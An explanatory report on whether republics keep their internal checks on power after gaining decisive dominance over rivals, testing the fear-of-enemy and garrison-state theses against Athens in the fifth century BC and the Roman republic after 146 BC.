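# Whether republics stay democratic after gaining decisive dominance over their rivals

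## What the question means and how to test it

Political writers have argued since antiquity about what happens inside a republic once no outside power can threaten it. The two best-known cases had opposite outcomes. Rome destroyed Carthage, its last great rival, in 146 BC, and within about 120 years the republic had given way to one-man rule. Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 with the strongest navy in the world, and Parliament then widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The question has some practical interest again because a democracy might gain a comparable lead through artificial intelligence, but nearly all the evidence is much older than computers.

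### Republics, checks and dominance

This report uses "republic" broadly, to mean a state whose rulers hold office under law and answer to a body of citizens. The size of that body varies greatly. Women and slaves had no vote in Athens or Rome, and most British men had none until the 1880s. Britain kept its monarch throughout, but it still qualifies because its ministers could govern only with the support of Parliament. Because the starting points differ so much, a fair test compares each state with its own past.

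Internal checks are the means by which a state's own people and institutions can restrain those in power. Voters can remove rulers, courts and legislatures can overrule them, and soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse to obey them. Refusal doesn't require a constitution. It works whenever rulers depend on people who might say no, so it can disappear without any change in the law if rulers stop needing those people.

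Checks on power are harder to measure than a list of institutions would suggest. In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) distinguished "authority", meaning what people formally expect, from "control", meaning who holds effective power. He used the term instrumental democracy for cases where many people share both. Where a few people hold both and merely speak in the name of the people, he used the term "mystic" democracy, which he did not consider democracy at all. Rome kept its Senate and consuls under the emperors, so anyone who counted surviving institutions would have missed the end of the republic.

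A state has decisive dominance when no rival, alone or in a likely coalition, could defeat it or force it to change course. Very few states have met that standard everywhere and in every kind of power. After defeating Pakistan in 1971, India was the strongest state in South Asia but still had China on its northern border. Britain led the world at sea, but at the start of the twentieth century it could not have matched Russia and Germany together on land, according to a University of Plymouth essay on the battleship HMS *Centurion*. A state can also lead the world in trade and finance with a small army. Dominance therefore varies in degree, and it can be regional or global, military or economic. A republic that still faces a threat can only partly show whether republics stay democratic without one.

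### Three predictions

The oldest answer is that a dangerous rival keeps a republic united and disciplined, so losing the rival corrupts it. This is the fear-of-enemy thesis, or *metus hostilis*. Its best-known advocate is the Roman historian Sallust, who dated Rome's decline from the fall of Carthage. Rehman (2021), in *Metus Hostilis*, an essay on American strategy, finds the idea earlier, in Plato, Aristotle and Thucydides. Koutroumpas (1988), in *Metus Hostilis as a Factor of Roman History According to Sallust*, considers it more Greek than Roman and finds its core in Aristotle's *Politics*.

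In Rehman's account, Sallust argues that citizens who face a common danger put off their quarrels over money and office. They also watch how their leaders handle foreign policy, because their lives depend on it. On this argument, victory removes the reason for both habits and brings in plunder and foreign money, which enriches some families far more than others. A small group can then take over the treasury, the provinces and the public offices while everybody else has stopped paying attention.

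Plutarch has the senator Scipio Nasica plead for sparing Carthage because it was too weak to conquer Rome and too strong for Romans to despise. Rehman suspects that later writers wrongly attributed this argument to Nasica, but it still gives the thesis a usable condition. The rival must be frightening but unable to win, so nobody in this tradition has to hold that more danger is always better. If the thesis is right, checks should hold up while such a rival exists, weaken after it falls, and recover if another appears. Rehman argues that competition with China could bring about such a recovery in the United States by disciplining American politics.

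Holders of the garrison-state thesis expect the reverse, because they think external danger concentrates power in the executive and the military, so safety favours liberty. The German historian Otto Hintze (1861–1940) made an early version of this argument. According to the encyclopedia article *Otto Hintze*, he held that the state began as a military organisation, and that constant tension between states required standing armies and an efficient administration to pay for them. That burden falls most heavily on states with open land frontiers, which need a large army at home in peace as well as war, while an island can rely on ships. A ruler who commands a large army at home can turn it on the assembly that votes his taxes.

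Lasswell's 1941 essay gave the thesis its name. It was about rule by soldiers in a society with modern technology, which he thought had no precedent. He called the soldiers "specialists on violence" and expected them to displace businessmen, the specialists on bargaining, as the most powerful group. Aircraft were important to his reasoning because bombing exposes civilians to as much danger as troops. The whole nation therefore becomes a single military enterprise, and the people who direct the fighting must also manage factories, morale and public opinion.

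Lasswell then described how political institutions would change. Plebiscites would replace elections, which is a loss even if everyone still votes, because an election lets people form and express opinions while a plebiscite only lets them display unanimity. The rulers would suppress rival parties and either abolish the legislature or keep an assembly that met briefly each year to ratify their decisions. They would choose their successors, mostly from the officer corps. Lasswell offered this as a "developmental construct", a picture of a probable future that might help scholars decide what to study first, and said it was not inevitable.

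His essay is about danger, and readers have to infer the claim that safety undoes the damage. Two of his remarks weaken that inference. He expected the rulers of a garrison state to use war scares to keep people willing to give up consumption, and to resort to actual bloodshed once the scares stopped working. If he was right, a government might still rule by fear after the original danger had passed and it had no serious rival. He also asked whether the garrison state might first appear in a single world-state under one great power, so he evidently did not think that winning would undo the damage.

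Gibler (2012) addresses safety explicitly in *The Territorial Peace*, arguing that threats to a state's home territory centralise power in three ways. People care intensely about their own land, so leaders must put security first. Defending land takes large standing armies, which leaders can use for repression in peacetime. Domestic opponents support the leader, which gives him a good opportunity to make greater executive power permanent. Gibler concludes that this is why peace and democracy tend to go together.

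Like Sallust, Gibler thinks an outside threat makes rivals at home unite. Sallust took this unity as a sign of health, while Gibler takes it as the moment when checks on the leader fail. *Fear of Enemies and Collective Action*, a history of the idea from Greek thought to the twentieth-century realists, calls the underlying process "negative association", meaning that groups form, and hold together in a crisis, because they share an enemy. Both sides accept that this happens, so evidence for it can't settle their disagreement about whether a united people still restrains its rulers.

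Gibler's version also complicates any test on dominant states. His cause is threat to home territory, and a state can be free of that without dominating anyone. The Channel protected Britain, and two oceans protected the United States, long before either became the leading power. If British politics grew freer in the nineteenth century, that fits the garrison-state thesis, but the reason may be geography much more than the victory at Waterloo. A second complication is that a republic that had to build a huge military to win might keep it afterwards. The same thesis would then predict that restrictions ease in one country and persist for a long time in another. The size of the forces and the legal powers that remain after the danger passes should show which of these happened.

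A third view is that domestic causes determine whether a republic stays democratic, and that its external position matters little. Thomas Ertman's history of European state-building, *Birth of the Leviathan*, is a good example. As the London Review of Books' review explains his argument, European states were at war, or preparing for it, for most of a thousand years. If danger determined how a country was governed, they should all have ended up with similar governments, but Ertman finds four quite different kinds.

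| | Private or noble hold on public office | Bureaucratic administration |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rulers | France, the Iberian peninsula, Italy | German states, Denmark |
| Rulers limited by assemblies | Poland, Hungary | Britain, Sweden |

In his account, whether rulers became absolute depended on local government in the earliest phase of state-building. On the fringes of Charlemagne's old empire, counties governed themselves, and national assemblies representing territories grew out of them. These assemblies had local roots, brought nobles and other orders together in one body, and could resist a king. In the empire's former core, feudal fragmentation had destroyed the county organisations, and rulers later rebuilt local government from the top down. Assemblies there sat in separate chambers for each order and were too weak to resist their rulers.

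Poland and Hungary fit the garrison-state thesis poorly. Both faced grave military threats, but the danger weakened the executive because nobles used the kings' need for help to extract further concessions. Ottoman armies crushed Hungary in the early sixteenth century, and Poland's neighbours had divided up all of its territory by the end of the eighteenth.

Britain is also a difficult case, because the historian John Brewer showed that its eighteenth-century state was large, militarised and highly bureaucratic. A fleet needs officials and tax collectors just as an army does. This powerful war-making state existed alongside a powerful Parliament. The usual explanation is that Britain stayed free because its navy spared it both a standing army and the large bureaucracy needed to support one. Brewer's finding weakens the claim about bureaucracy more than the claim about force, because ships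 are expensive to run but aren't much use against a crowd in an inland town.

Ertman holds a moderate version of the domestic view. He took the observation about county self-government from Hintze, who evidently did not think that military pressure explained everything. Ertman also gives external pressure a role of its own, arguing that when a state first faced sustained military competition helps to explain whether it got modern officials or men who owned their posts. He left out the city-states and the Swiss and Dutch confederations, which are the closest counterparts to Athens and Rome in his period. His evidence covers how checks survive danger much better than how they survive victory. The domestic view predicts that a dominant republic's institutions will continue on whatever trend they were following before its last rival fell.

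### How to compare the cases

Only a handful of republics have come near decisive dominance, and some of them are famous because of how they ended. Statistical tests can cover many more countries, but most countries in any large sample have never dominated anyone, so neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Asking the same four questions about each case at least makes it harder to select only the evidence that suits a favourite theory.

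1. How decisive was the dominance, and when did it begin? A decline that started before the last rival fell can't be a result of the fall. The date when citizens stopped feeling afraid may also differ from the date when they became safe.
2. What happened to elections, to courts and the legislature, and to control of armed force? These can move separately. A state might extend the vote in the same decades in which its executive gains a free hand over war.
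3. By what channel could dominance have caused the change? Two events in sequence prove little without some account of how the first produced the second.
4. What else could explain it? Geography, economic growth, inequality and institutions inherited from before the victory are the obvious candidates.

Five channels run from dominance abroad to weaker checks at home.

- Revenue that does not depend on citizens: tribute, plunder or foreign rents let rulers pay for government without asking taxpayers to agree.
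- Armed force loyal to a person: soldiers who get their pay and prospects from a commander may follow him against the law.
- Emergency powers kept after the danger: authority that suspended ordinary limits on government, in order to meet a threat, stays in force when the threat is over.
- Loss of a common enemy: factions that had put their quarrels aside have no further reason to do so.
- Rulers' reduced need for citizens' cooperation: when fighting and production take fewer people, rulers risk less by ignoring the rest.

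The loss of a common enemy is part of Sallust's argument, while the retention of emergency powers is part of Lasswell's. Lasswell noted that the great powers had given military authority enormous scope in emergencies, but he denied that this made these countries garrison states, because the authority was neither permanent nor generally accepted. By his standard, a test should look for emergency powers that remain after the emergency ends.

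Rulers' need for cooperation matters to both theses. Lasswell thought that machines were making unskilled labour less valuable in production and in war, and he expected rulers to treat unskilled workers with less consideration as a result, except where the state relied on them as fighters and had to show them steady respect. He also expected the shared danger of air war to push rulers to even out incomes to keep up morale. So even in his very dark picture, an enemy forces rulers to give ordinary people something. This version of the fear-of-enemy thesis needs no theory of moral decay. Rulers bargain with the people they need for a war, and they need fewer of them once nobody is left to fight, or once machines, including AI, can do the fighting and the work.

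## Athens and its empire, 478–403 BC

Athens became more democratic in the decades when it acquired an empire. It lost its democracy twice, in 411 and 404 BC, both times after a military defeat. This sequence counts against the view that power abroad corrupts a republic directly. It fits better with the view of Thucydides, an Athenian general and historian who lived through these events, that success had led the Athenians into the decisions that ruined them.

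### From league to empire

The empire began as an alliance. Greek forces under Athens and Sparta defeated a Persian invasion in 480 and 479, and by the end of 478 Athens alone led the Greeks who wanted to keep fighting. Historians call their alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury. Some members supplied warships and crews, while others paid money, called tribute. Athenians commanded the fleet and managed the funds.

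Coercion started almost at once, according to the historian Moses Finley's essay on the empire's costs and benefits, reprinted in Low's *The Athenian Empire*. Athens forced the town of Carystus to join the Delian League and besieged Naxos when it tried to leave. By about 466 the league had destroyed the Persian fleet at the river Eurymedon and so achieved its formal purpose, but Athens kept it going. When Thasos tried to withdraw soon afterwards, Athens besieged it for more than two years and forced it back in. Most allies meanwhile chose to pay money instead of sending ships, which funded an Athenian navy they could no longer resist. Eventually only Chios and Lesbos still had fleets in the league.

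Many historians date the empire from 454, the usual date for the treasury's move from Delos to Athens. Finley considers the move a symbol of a change that had already happened, and doubts whether it came as late as 454. Thucydides doesn't mention the move, but he puts the first assessment of tribute at 460 talents a year, and has the statesman Pericles say in 431 that the allies brought in 600 talents a year. A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, or 6,000 drachmas, and an unskilled labourer earned one drachma a day.

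Finley trusts only the second figure, 600 talents. The league's founders needed ships, so a total in cash alone would have meant little to them, and the surviving lists usually record payments below 400 talents. He thinks the 600 talents included indemnities and the profits of confiscated mines. Xenophon, a younger Athenian writer, put the city's whole revenue at 1,000 talents, so the empire supplied roughly three-fifths of it. Athens' coin reserve once reached 9,700 talents.

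No Greek state could match Athens at sea, but Athens was much weaker on land. One of the best sources on this weakness is an anonymous Athenian pamphlet, the *Constitution of the Athenians*, wrongly attributed to Xenophon. Modern scholars call its author the "Old Oligarch". Osborne notes in *The Old Oligarch* that no direct evidence shows who he was or when he wrote. *The Old Oligarch* (2012), an introduction to the text, gives the consensus date as after 446 and probably before 424. The pamphlet's author says that Athenian infantry was weaker than the enemy's and only needed to be stronger than the allies'. He adds that the one thing Athens lacked was being an island. Because it was not one, an enemy could march in and burn the farms, as Sparta did five times between 431 and 425.

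Athens never had decisive dominance. It ruled the Aegean, but Sparta could beat it in a land battle, and Persia remained far richer than either.

### Democracy widened as the empire grew

Athens already had a popular assembly and a council of citizens chosen by lot when the league began. The large change came between summer 462 and summer 461. Until then the Areopagus, a council of former chief magistrates who sat for life, had supervised officials and guarded the laws. Aristotle reports in *The Athenian Constitution* that a politician named Ephialtes stripped it of these powers and divided them between the Council of Five Hundred, the assembly and the jury courts. Officials now answered to ordinary citizens for their conduct in office.

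Other measures made it possible for poorer men to use these rights. Pericles introduced pay for jurors, probably in the 450s. According to Aristotle, he did so because he could not match the private generosity of his rich opponent Cimon, so he gave the people their own money. From 457/6 the chief magistracies, the archonships, were open to the third-highest of the four property classes. The law never opened them to the fourth and poorest class, but by Aristotle's time this bar had lapsed in practice because no candidate would say he belonged to that class.

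Athenian citizens gained rights in this period, but citizenship itself became more restricted. In 451/0 the assembly passed Pericles' proposal to limit it to people with two Athenian parents, where an Athenian father had been enough before. Aristotle says the reason was the large number of citizens. The law excluded many children of mixed marriages at a time when the privileges of citizenship were becoming more valuable. Resident foreigners and the allies who paid the tribute still had no vote.

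Raaflaub, in *Archaic and Classical Greece*, writes that within two decades the league became a centralised naval empire and Athens fully realised its democracy. P. J. Rhodes's chapter *Democracy and Empire* (2009), in a volume edited by Loren Samons, describes a dispute over the harshest surviving decrees about the allies, which some scholars have redated from around 450 to the 420s. If they are right, Athens had finished its main democratic reforms before its rule became most severe. Finley distrusts dating a decree by how harsh it sounds, and his examples of coercion go back to the 470s. On either dating, Athens was expanding rights at home while it was subduing other Greeks.

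Athens therefore combined an empire with a democracy that worked in practice. In 430, with a plague in the city and Spartan troops burning the countryside, the Athenians removed Pericles from his command and fined him. They soon re-elected him, but they had shown that they could dismiss the most powerful man in the empire during a war.

It is harder to say whether safety encouraged the reforms. Ephialtes introduced them a few years after the victory at the Eurymedon had pushed Persia back, which fits the garrison-state thesis. But in the same period, Sparta insulted Athens by sending home Athenian troops who had come to help put down a revolt. Athens broke off the alliance and exiled Cimon, Sparta's leading supporter in the city. Because Athens gained a new enemy as the Persian threat receded, the timing doesn't show which of the two theses is right.

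### Why the rich needed the rowers

The Old Oligarch despised democracy and had little reason to invent an argument in its favour, but he begins by explaining why it made sense. He says the poor were right to have more than the rich because they manned the ships that gave the city its power. In his view, the steersmen, boatswains, lookouts and shipwrights contributed far more than the hoplites, the heavy infantry who came from families that could afford armour. It therefore seemed fair to him that anyone should be able to hold office and speak in the assembly.

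Athens depended on its poor to row the fleet. A trireme, the standard warship, needed about 200 men, of whom 170 rowed. Finley estimates that Athens kept 100 triremes in service and another 200 in dry dock, and those in service alone needed about 20,000 men. The rich could pay to equip a ship and could command it, but there were never enough of them to row a fleet. If the poor refused to serve, tribute would stop, and so might the imported grain that fed the city.

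The Old Oligarch observes that the poor left the generalships and cavalry commands to influential men, because bad leadership there could get everyone killed, and sought the offices that carried a salary. They also gained power over the allies through the courts. Athens made allied citizens bring important cases to Athenian juries, so a visiting aristocrat had to flatter whichever jurors were sitting that day. The Old Oligarch says that if the trials had been held in the allies' own cities, the allies would have courted only the generals and ambassadors who sailed out to them. Ordinary jurors therefore handled imperial business that might otherwise have helped a few commanders build personal followings.

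Athens relied on oared warships to hold its empire, so it continued to need many rowers. This runs against one of the usual worries about dominance, that ruling other states might make a government less dependent on its own people. The general theory that mass armies produce wider rights also starts from the state's need for military manpower.

Athens had a large fleet before it had an empire, and foreigners rowed in it alongside citizens. The fleet gave poor Athenians bargaining power, and they already had an assembly in which to use it. Rowing alone did not produce democracy. Corinth and Aegina had substantial navies under oligarchies, governments in which a wealthy minority ruled, and Chios may have been a moderate oligarchy while it sent ships to the league.

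### Whether tribute paid for democracy

Finley's explanation instead starts with money. He knew of no other Greek state that regularly paid citizens for holding office or spread the offices so widely. He thought such a radical step needed unusual conditions, and that the empire supplied both the money and the political motive. Aristotle had made a similar connection, claiming that tribute, taxes and the allies together maintained more than 20,000 men.

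A. H. M. Jones, a historian of Athenian democracy, objected that Athens kept paying for public service after it lost its empire in 404. Finley replied that institutions often outlive the conditions that created them, and gave trial by jury as an example. He thereby defended the claim about origins, but also conceded that a democracy might need an empire only to get started.

By modern estimates, Athens spent about 150 talents a year on political pay and clerical help in the 420s. If Xenophon's total for Athenian revenue is right, about 400 talents a year came from sources at home, enough to cover this spending. At a drachma a day for each man, the crew of one trireme cost a talent a month. Plutarch, writing much later, says that Athens kept 60 ships at sea for eight months of the year. Historians doubt the details, but such a force would have cost 480 talents a year at that rate, or 240 at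 the half-drachma that rowers had earned earlier. Pritchard, in *Public Spending and Democracy in Classical Athens*, likewise finds that the Athenians spent many times more on war than on politics or religion.

Imperial revenue mostly paid for the navy that held the empire, which left domestic revenue free for juries and councils. The empire also helped keep the peace between classes. Finley points out that the rich got splendid temples and the largest fleet in Greece without paying higher taxes for them. Some also acquired estates abroad. One, Oionias, owned land on the island of Euboea that the state later sold for more than 81 talents, if the inscription is correct. Perhaps 10,000 poorer citizens received confiscated land or rents from it over the life of the empire. Finley found no Athenian who opposed the empire as such.

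Jamal (2023) explains in *Democracy and Imperialism* that Josiah Ober and Kurt Raaflaub disagree about whether the empire shaped Athenian democracy or democracy shaped the empire. Ober concentrates on material gains, describing the Athenians as living partly on rents from the empire: commanders took booty, poor men got farms, and people of all classes drew public pay. Raaflaub gives more weight to the kind of citizen that democracy produced. People who spent much of their lives on public business favoured an ambitious foreign policy and came to think their own freedom depended on ruling others. Yet he also holds that the empire made democracy possible, through social change as well as money. If he is right on both counts, the Athenian record is weaker evidence that dominance helps democracy, because democracy partly caused the dominance.

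The fourth century is a better test because Athens then lacked most of this income. In the 390s, within about a decade of losing the empire, it introduced pay for citizens who attended the assembly, which cost about 45 talents a year by the 330s. A second Athenian league, which began in 378/7, brought in much less than the first, and ancient speakers give totals of 60 and 45 talents for its later years. The historian M. H. Hansen argues that Athens stopped paying most of its magistrates in this period. Pritchard (2014), in *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, disagrees and notes that Hansen's case rests on the lack of references to this pay in the sources. Even if Hansen is right about magistrates, assembly pay is stronger evidence against Finley than Jones's original point, because the Athenians had to decide to create it and find the money for it, while an old institution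 can survive from habit.

Evidence from the allied cities gives Finley some support. *Athens and Its Allies* (2023) quotes Donald Bradeen, who doubted that the poor really controlled even the nominally democratic allies, because that would require a state able to pay salaries on a large scale. Athens first had such resources because of its empire, and later managed with domestic revenue and a smaller navy.

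The rowers' bargaining power declined too. Athens came to rely heavily on hired crews. In 362 one ship's commander rejected the citizens the authorities had conscripted for him because he considered them few and incapable, and he hired better men. Poor citizens nevertheless kept their political rights until 322. By then, despite two interruptions, they had nearly 140 years of practice in running the courts and the assembly since Ephialtes' reforms.

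### The coup of 411

In 415 the assembly sent a large expedition to conquer Sicily. Two years later the Syracusans and their allies destroyed it, along with the fleet sent to reinforce it. Sparta had by then put a permanent garrison at Decelea, inside Athenian territory. Some of the allies revolted, and Persia offered to finance a Spartan fleet in the Aegean. Tribute was now uncertain, and rich Athenians faced the cost of a war that the empire had been paying for.

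In his eighth book, Thucydides describes what followed. Alcibiades, an exiled Athenian general who was advising the Persian governor Tissaphernes, let the officers of the Athenian fleet at Samos know that Persia might switch sides and pay Athens if it gave up democracy. Some of the officers were rich and already wanted power for themselves. Phrynichus, a general who later joined the oligarchs himself, warned that the allies would not become more loyal under an oligarchy, since upper-class Athenians had instigated most of the empire's crimes and taken most of its profits.

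Their envoy Peisander then went to Athens. He asked each objector in the assembly how else the city could be saved, now that the enemy had Persian money and as many ships as Athens. Nobody had an answer. The people disliked the plan but accepted it, partly because they expected to reverse it later.

The Persian deal soon collapsed, and the conspirators went ahead without it. Oligarchic clubs murdered several opponents, and citizens stopped speaking against them because nobody knew who else belonged to the plot. In 411 an assembly at Colonus, outside the city walls, abolished the procedure that let any citizen prosecute the author of an illegal proposal. It then gave power to a council of Four Hundred. The council was supposed to share power with 5,000 citizens who could afford their own equipment, but it never published a list of them. As Pritchard notes, the new regime ended pay for all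 magistrates except the nine archons. Armed men went to the council chamber, handed the democratic councillors the rest of their salaries and told them to leave.

Thousands of the poorest citizens were at Samos with the fleet and could not vote. When the news reached them, the crews and soldiers dismissed the commanders they distrusted, elected others, and swore to keep the democracy and continue the war. They reasoned that the city had rebelled against them. They outnumbered the men at home and had the ships that could compel the allies to pay. The Old Oligarch had argued that Athens owed its power to its rowers, and those rowers now threatened the men who held the city. The common people of Samos also supported them, as de Ste. Croix (1954) emphasises in *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, and stayed loyal to Athens until the end of the war.

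The Four Hundred could neither pay this fleet nor command it. They asked Sparta for peace and began to fortify a pier at the harbour, and many Athenians suspected they meant to let the enemy in. The hoplites building the fort mutinied and tore it down. Soon afterwards a Spartan squadron defeated the few ships left at home, and Euboea, which supplied much of the city's food, revolted. The Athenians met again, deposed the Four Hundred after about four months and gave power to the Five Thousand. Full democracy returned in 410, after the fleet won a major victory at Cyzicus.

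The danger from a rival persuaded the assembly to surrender its powers, much as the garrison-state thesis would predict. It also divided Athenians, whereas the fear-of-enemy thesis predicts that it would unite them. A nearby rival can be an ally for citizens who want to overthrow their own constitution. The Old Oligarch had expected such division, writing that if Athens were an island, no rebels would attack the democracy, because they could not hope to bring in an enemy by land.

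### The Thirty and the restoration

The second coup depended even more on foreign force. The Persian prince Cyrus paid for a Spartan fleet, and in 405 its commander Lysander captured nearly all the Athenian ships at Aegospotami. He then blockaded the city until hunger forced it to surrender. Sparta allowed Athens to keep twelve ships, had the walls to the harbour pulled down and required the city to follow its lead abroad.

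Lysander supported the Athenians who wanted an oligarchy, and Aristotle says fear of him compelled the people to vote for it. The board they appointed, known as the Thirty, was supposed to draft laws but instead ruled the city. It brought in a Spartan garrison, restricted political rights to 3,000 men and disarmed everyone else. Aristotle says it killed at least 1,500 people.

This time the democrats had no fleet at Samos. Thrasybulus, whom the crews there had elected general in 411, occupied the border fort of Phyle with about seventy men. More exiles joined him, and they seized the harbour town and killed Critias, the leader of the Thirty, in battle. Lysander came back to crush them, but the Spartan king Pausanias distrusted Lysander's growing influence, so he took over the campaign and arranged a settlement. Democracy returned in 403 with an amnesty for everyone except the Thirty and a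 few of their officials, and even these men could stay if they let their conduct be examined.

In 403 Athens had no navy that the poor could refuse to row, so their bargaining power as rowers can't explain the restoration of democracy. Exiles willing to fight and a quarrel inside Sparta explain it better. The Four Hundred won votes with the prospect of Persian money, and the Thirty had Spartan troops, so neither group of oligarchs got its means of taking power from the empire.

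### Thucydides on overreach

Both coups followed defeats, but the empire may have caused those defeats and so may be partly to blame for the coups. Thucydides argues that Pericles had a cautious plan for the war with Sparta, in which Athens would look after its fleet, avoid large land battles and make no new conquests until the war was over. Pericles could hold the people to this plan because he was respected enough to contradict them. His successors were more evenly matched, and they competed by offering the people what they wanted.

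Thucydides' harshest example is Cleon. In 427 he persuaded the assembly to vote to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a rebellious city on Lesbos, and enslave the women and children. The assembly reversed its decision the next day, after his opponent Diodotus argued that a massacre would only discourage future rebels from surrendering. In 425, after Athens trapped a Spartan force near Pylos, Sparta offered peace. Cleon urged the assembly to demand more, and it refused the offer.

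The Sicilian expedition is the clearest case. Thucydides says that most Athenians had little idea of Sicily's size when they voted to attack it. Ordinary soldiers expected immediate wages and conquests that would pay wages for ever. People with doubts kept quiet for fear of seeming unpatriotic. The income that had helped to widen participation also gave voters a personal interest in expansion. Democratic institutions were fully working and could punish a general who failed, but nothing could make the assembly reconsider. Thucydides says that after the disaster the Athenians were furious with the speakers who had supported the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves.

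The vote also came during the peace made with Sparta in 421. Athens had recovered from the plague, a new generation had grown up and the treasury was filling again. This is good evidence for the fear-of-enemy thesis, since Athens made its worst decision of the war when its main enemy seemed least dangerous. The other examples fit less well, because the Athenians were at war when they voted for the massacre at Mytilene and refused the Spartan peace. A rival's presence did not reliably make them careful.

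Thucydides' account also needs some checking. He disliked Cleon, and he had lost his command and gone into exile after failing to save the city of Amphipolis in 424. On another question, whether the allies hated Athens, de Ste. Croix shows that Thucydides' detailed narrative repeatedly contradicts his general statements. Thucydides calls the Sicilian expedition a mistake, but he puts more of the blame on politicians at home who quarrelled over the leadership and failed to support the army properly. He also stresses how long Athens held out afterwards.

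The Athenians apparently concluded that their assembly needed legal limits. In 406, after a naval victory at Arginusae, the assembly condemned eight generals together for failing to rescue shipwrecked crews, although the law required a separate trial for each man. Xenophon reports that the crowd shouted down objections, saying it was monstrous to stop the people from doing what they wished. After 403 Athens ruled that no decree of the assembly could override a law, and it had separate panels of citizens make the laws. The democracy was more stable under these rules, though Athens had less power abroad. It lasted until 322, when Macedon defeated Athens and the Macedonian general Antipater took the vote from citizens with less than 2,000 drachmas of property.

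## Rome after the fall of Carthage, 146–27 BC

Foreign enemies helped bring down democracy at Athens both times, but the Roman republic fell to Roman armies when no foreign state could have conquered Italy. That makes Rome the most important case for the fear-of-enemy thesis, and the order of events partly supports it. But much of the damage came from the money and distant armies that victory brought, and Romans abandoned one important limit on power while they were terrified of an invasion.

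### How the republic restrained its leaders

The Romans divided power and let nobody hold it for long. Each year citizens elected two consuls, who commanded armies, ran the government and could block each other. They also elected ten tribunes to protect the plebs, the ordinary citizens. A single tribune could veto a bill or a decree of the Senate, and harming him was a religious crime. Only assemblies of citizens could pass laws. The Senate had about 300 members, mostly former magistrates, who normally served for life. Legally it could only advise, but in practice it controlled spending and decided where commanders went.

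In *The Histories*, Polybius explained how the consuls, the Senate and the people depended on one another. He was a Greek statesman who came to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC and got to know its leading men. A consul on campaign looked like an absolute ruler, he wrote, but his army got no grain, clothing or pay unless the Senate agreed. When his year ended, the Senate could replace him or extend his command. The people could reject any peace he made, and he had to account to them for his actions when he left office. The Senate could not even meet if one tribune objected. Citizens also had reasons to be careful about opposing the Senate, because many had a stake in public contracts that it could ease or cancel, and senators judged most of the important civil suits.

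Historians disagree about how much power Roman voters had. Paleo-Paz (2023), in *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'*, recounts that Ronald Syme saw a ruling class behind an institutional façade, and that Peter Brunt and Fergus Millar later returned attention to the people's role. Millar pointed out that only the people could legislate, and that politicians had to win over crowds in the Forum by speaking to them in person. He thought Rome should count as a kind of democracy. Henrik Mouritsen answers that hardly anyone could take part. By 70 BC Rome had about 900,000 registered male citizens living all over Italy. They could vote only by coming to the city, where the voting places held a small fraction of them. The assemblies also almost always approved the bills put to them.

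*Dominari illi volunt, vos liberi esse* (Elliott 2025) describes popular authority as highly symbolic and heavily constrained, but with real legal force in elections and assemblies. This seems a sensible starting point for comparison. Rome was much less democratic than Athens, so it had less democracy to lose. But even on Mouritsen's view, an ambitious noble faced annual elections, vetoes and jealous colleagues, and by 27 BC none of these could stop the man who controlled the army.

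### When Rome became dominant

In 202 BC Rome defeated the Carthaginian general Hannibal at Zama, and the peace treaty barred Carthage from fighting outside its own borders without Roman permission. In 168 Rome defeated Perseus, the king of Macedon. That summer a Roman envoy told the Seleucid king Antiochus IV, who was invading Egypt, to withdraw. The envoy drew a circle in the sand around the king and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. Antiochus agreed. In 146 Roman armies destroyed both Carthage and Corinth.

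The best date for Rome's decisive dominance is 168 BC, since after that year no state or likely coalition could have defeated it. Polybius thought much the same. He wrote his history to explain how Rome had brought nearly the whole known world under its rule in less than fifty-three years.

Rome probably still feared Carthage after it became dominant. Vogel-Weidemann (1989), in *Carthago delenda est*, draws on excavations which found that Carthage flourished between 200 and 146. The city seems to have fully developed its harbour only in those years, and archaeologists found the remains of ship-sheds and plenty of naval material. A fleet would have been little use against neighbouring Numidia, so any war Carthage was preparing for must have been with Rome. Vogel-Weidemann concludes that Roman fear of a revived Carthage was well founded, although cold calculation also played a part in the city's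 destruction. If she is right, Roman fear ended about twenty years after Roman dominance began, and changes that began between those points can't have resulted from the loss of an enemy.

### Money from abroad

In 167 BC, the treasure from Macedon was so large that the Senate stopped collecting the *tributum*, a tax on citizens' property that had helped pay for the legions. The Senate did not collect it again until 43 BC.

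The tax had given citizens some leverage because the government needed them to pay it. They had less leverage than a parliament that votes on taxes, since the Senate could impose the tax without asking an assembly. In 210, during the war with Hannibal, the consuls ordered citizens to supply and pay rowers for the fleet. Crowds protested that they had nothing left to give, and the senators handed over their own gold and silver first to set an example. Foreign treasure later let the government avoid such disputes for more than a century.

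Governors could also make fortunes for themselves. A governor had no equal colleague in his province, and a tribune's veto had no force more than a mile outside Rome. He could sell verdicts, demand gifts and requisition grain at prices he set himself, and his subjects could not vote against him. In 149 the Romans set up a permanent court to try governors for extortion, but its jurors were senators, who had governed provinces themselves or hoped to. In the late 120s the tribune Gaius Gracchus gave the juries to the equestrians, rich men outside the Senate, some of whom had money in the companies that collected provincial taxes. In 92 one of these juries convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus, whom ancient writers describe as an honest official who had protected the people of Asia from the tax collectors.

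Polybius admired Roman honesty. He wrote that Greek officials stole even when ten copyists were watching them, while Romans did not steal public money because they had sworn an oath. Sallust, however, writes in *The War with Jugurtha, 8* that in the 130s Romans serving in Spain assured the Numidian prince Jugurtha that anything could be bought at Rome. Both writers were generalising to make a moral point. The extortion court is better evidence. Rome set it up three years before Carthage fell, so extortion by officials was already a problem by then.

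### Violence inside the city

In 133 a tribune named Tiberius Gracchus proposed to enforce an old limit on how much public land one person could occupy, and to give the surplus to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Tiberius had the assembly vote Octavius out of office, which nobody had done before. He then proposed to equip the new farmers with the treasure of Attalus III of Pergamon, a king in Asia Minor who had left his kingdom to Rome, although the Senate had always controlled public finance. When Tiberius stood for a second year as tribune, the chief priest Scipio Nasica Serapio led a crowd of senators and attendants against him, and they clubbed him and perhaps 300 of his supporters to death.

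Both sides had broken a rule that the other depended on. Tiberius Gracchus showed that a majority could get rid of a veto, and tribunes were no longer safe after his opponents killed him. Foreign wealth made the quarrel worse, because the Pergamene treasure would have let a tribune pay for a large programme without the Senate. But no army took part, and the disputed land was in Italy.

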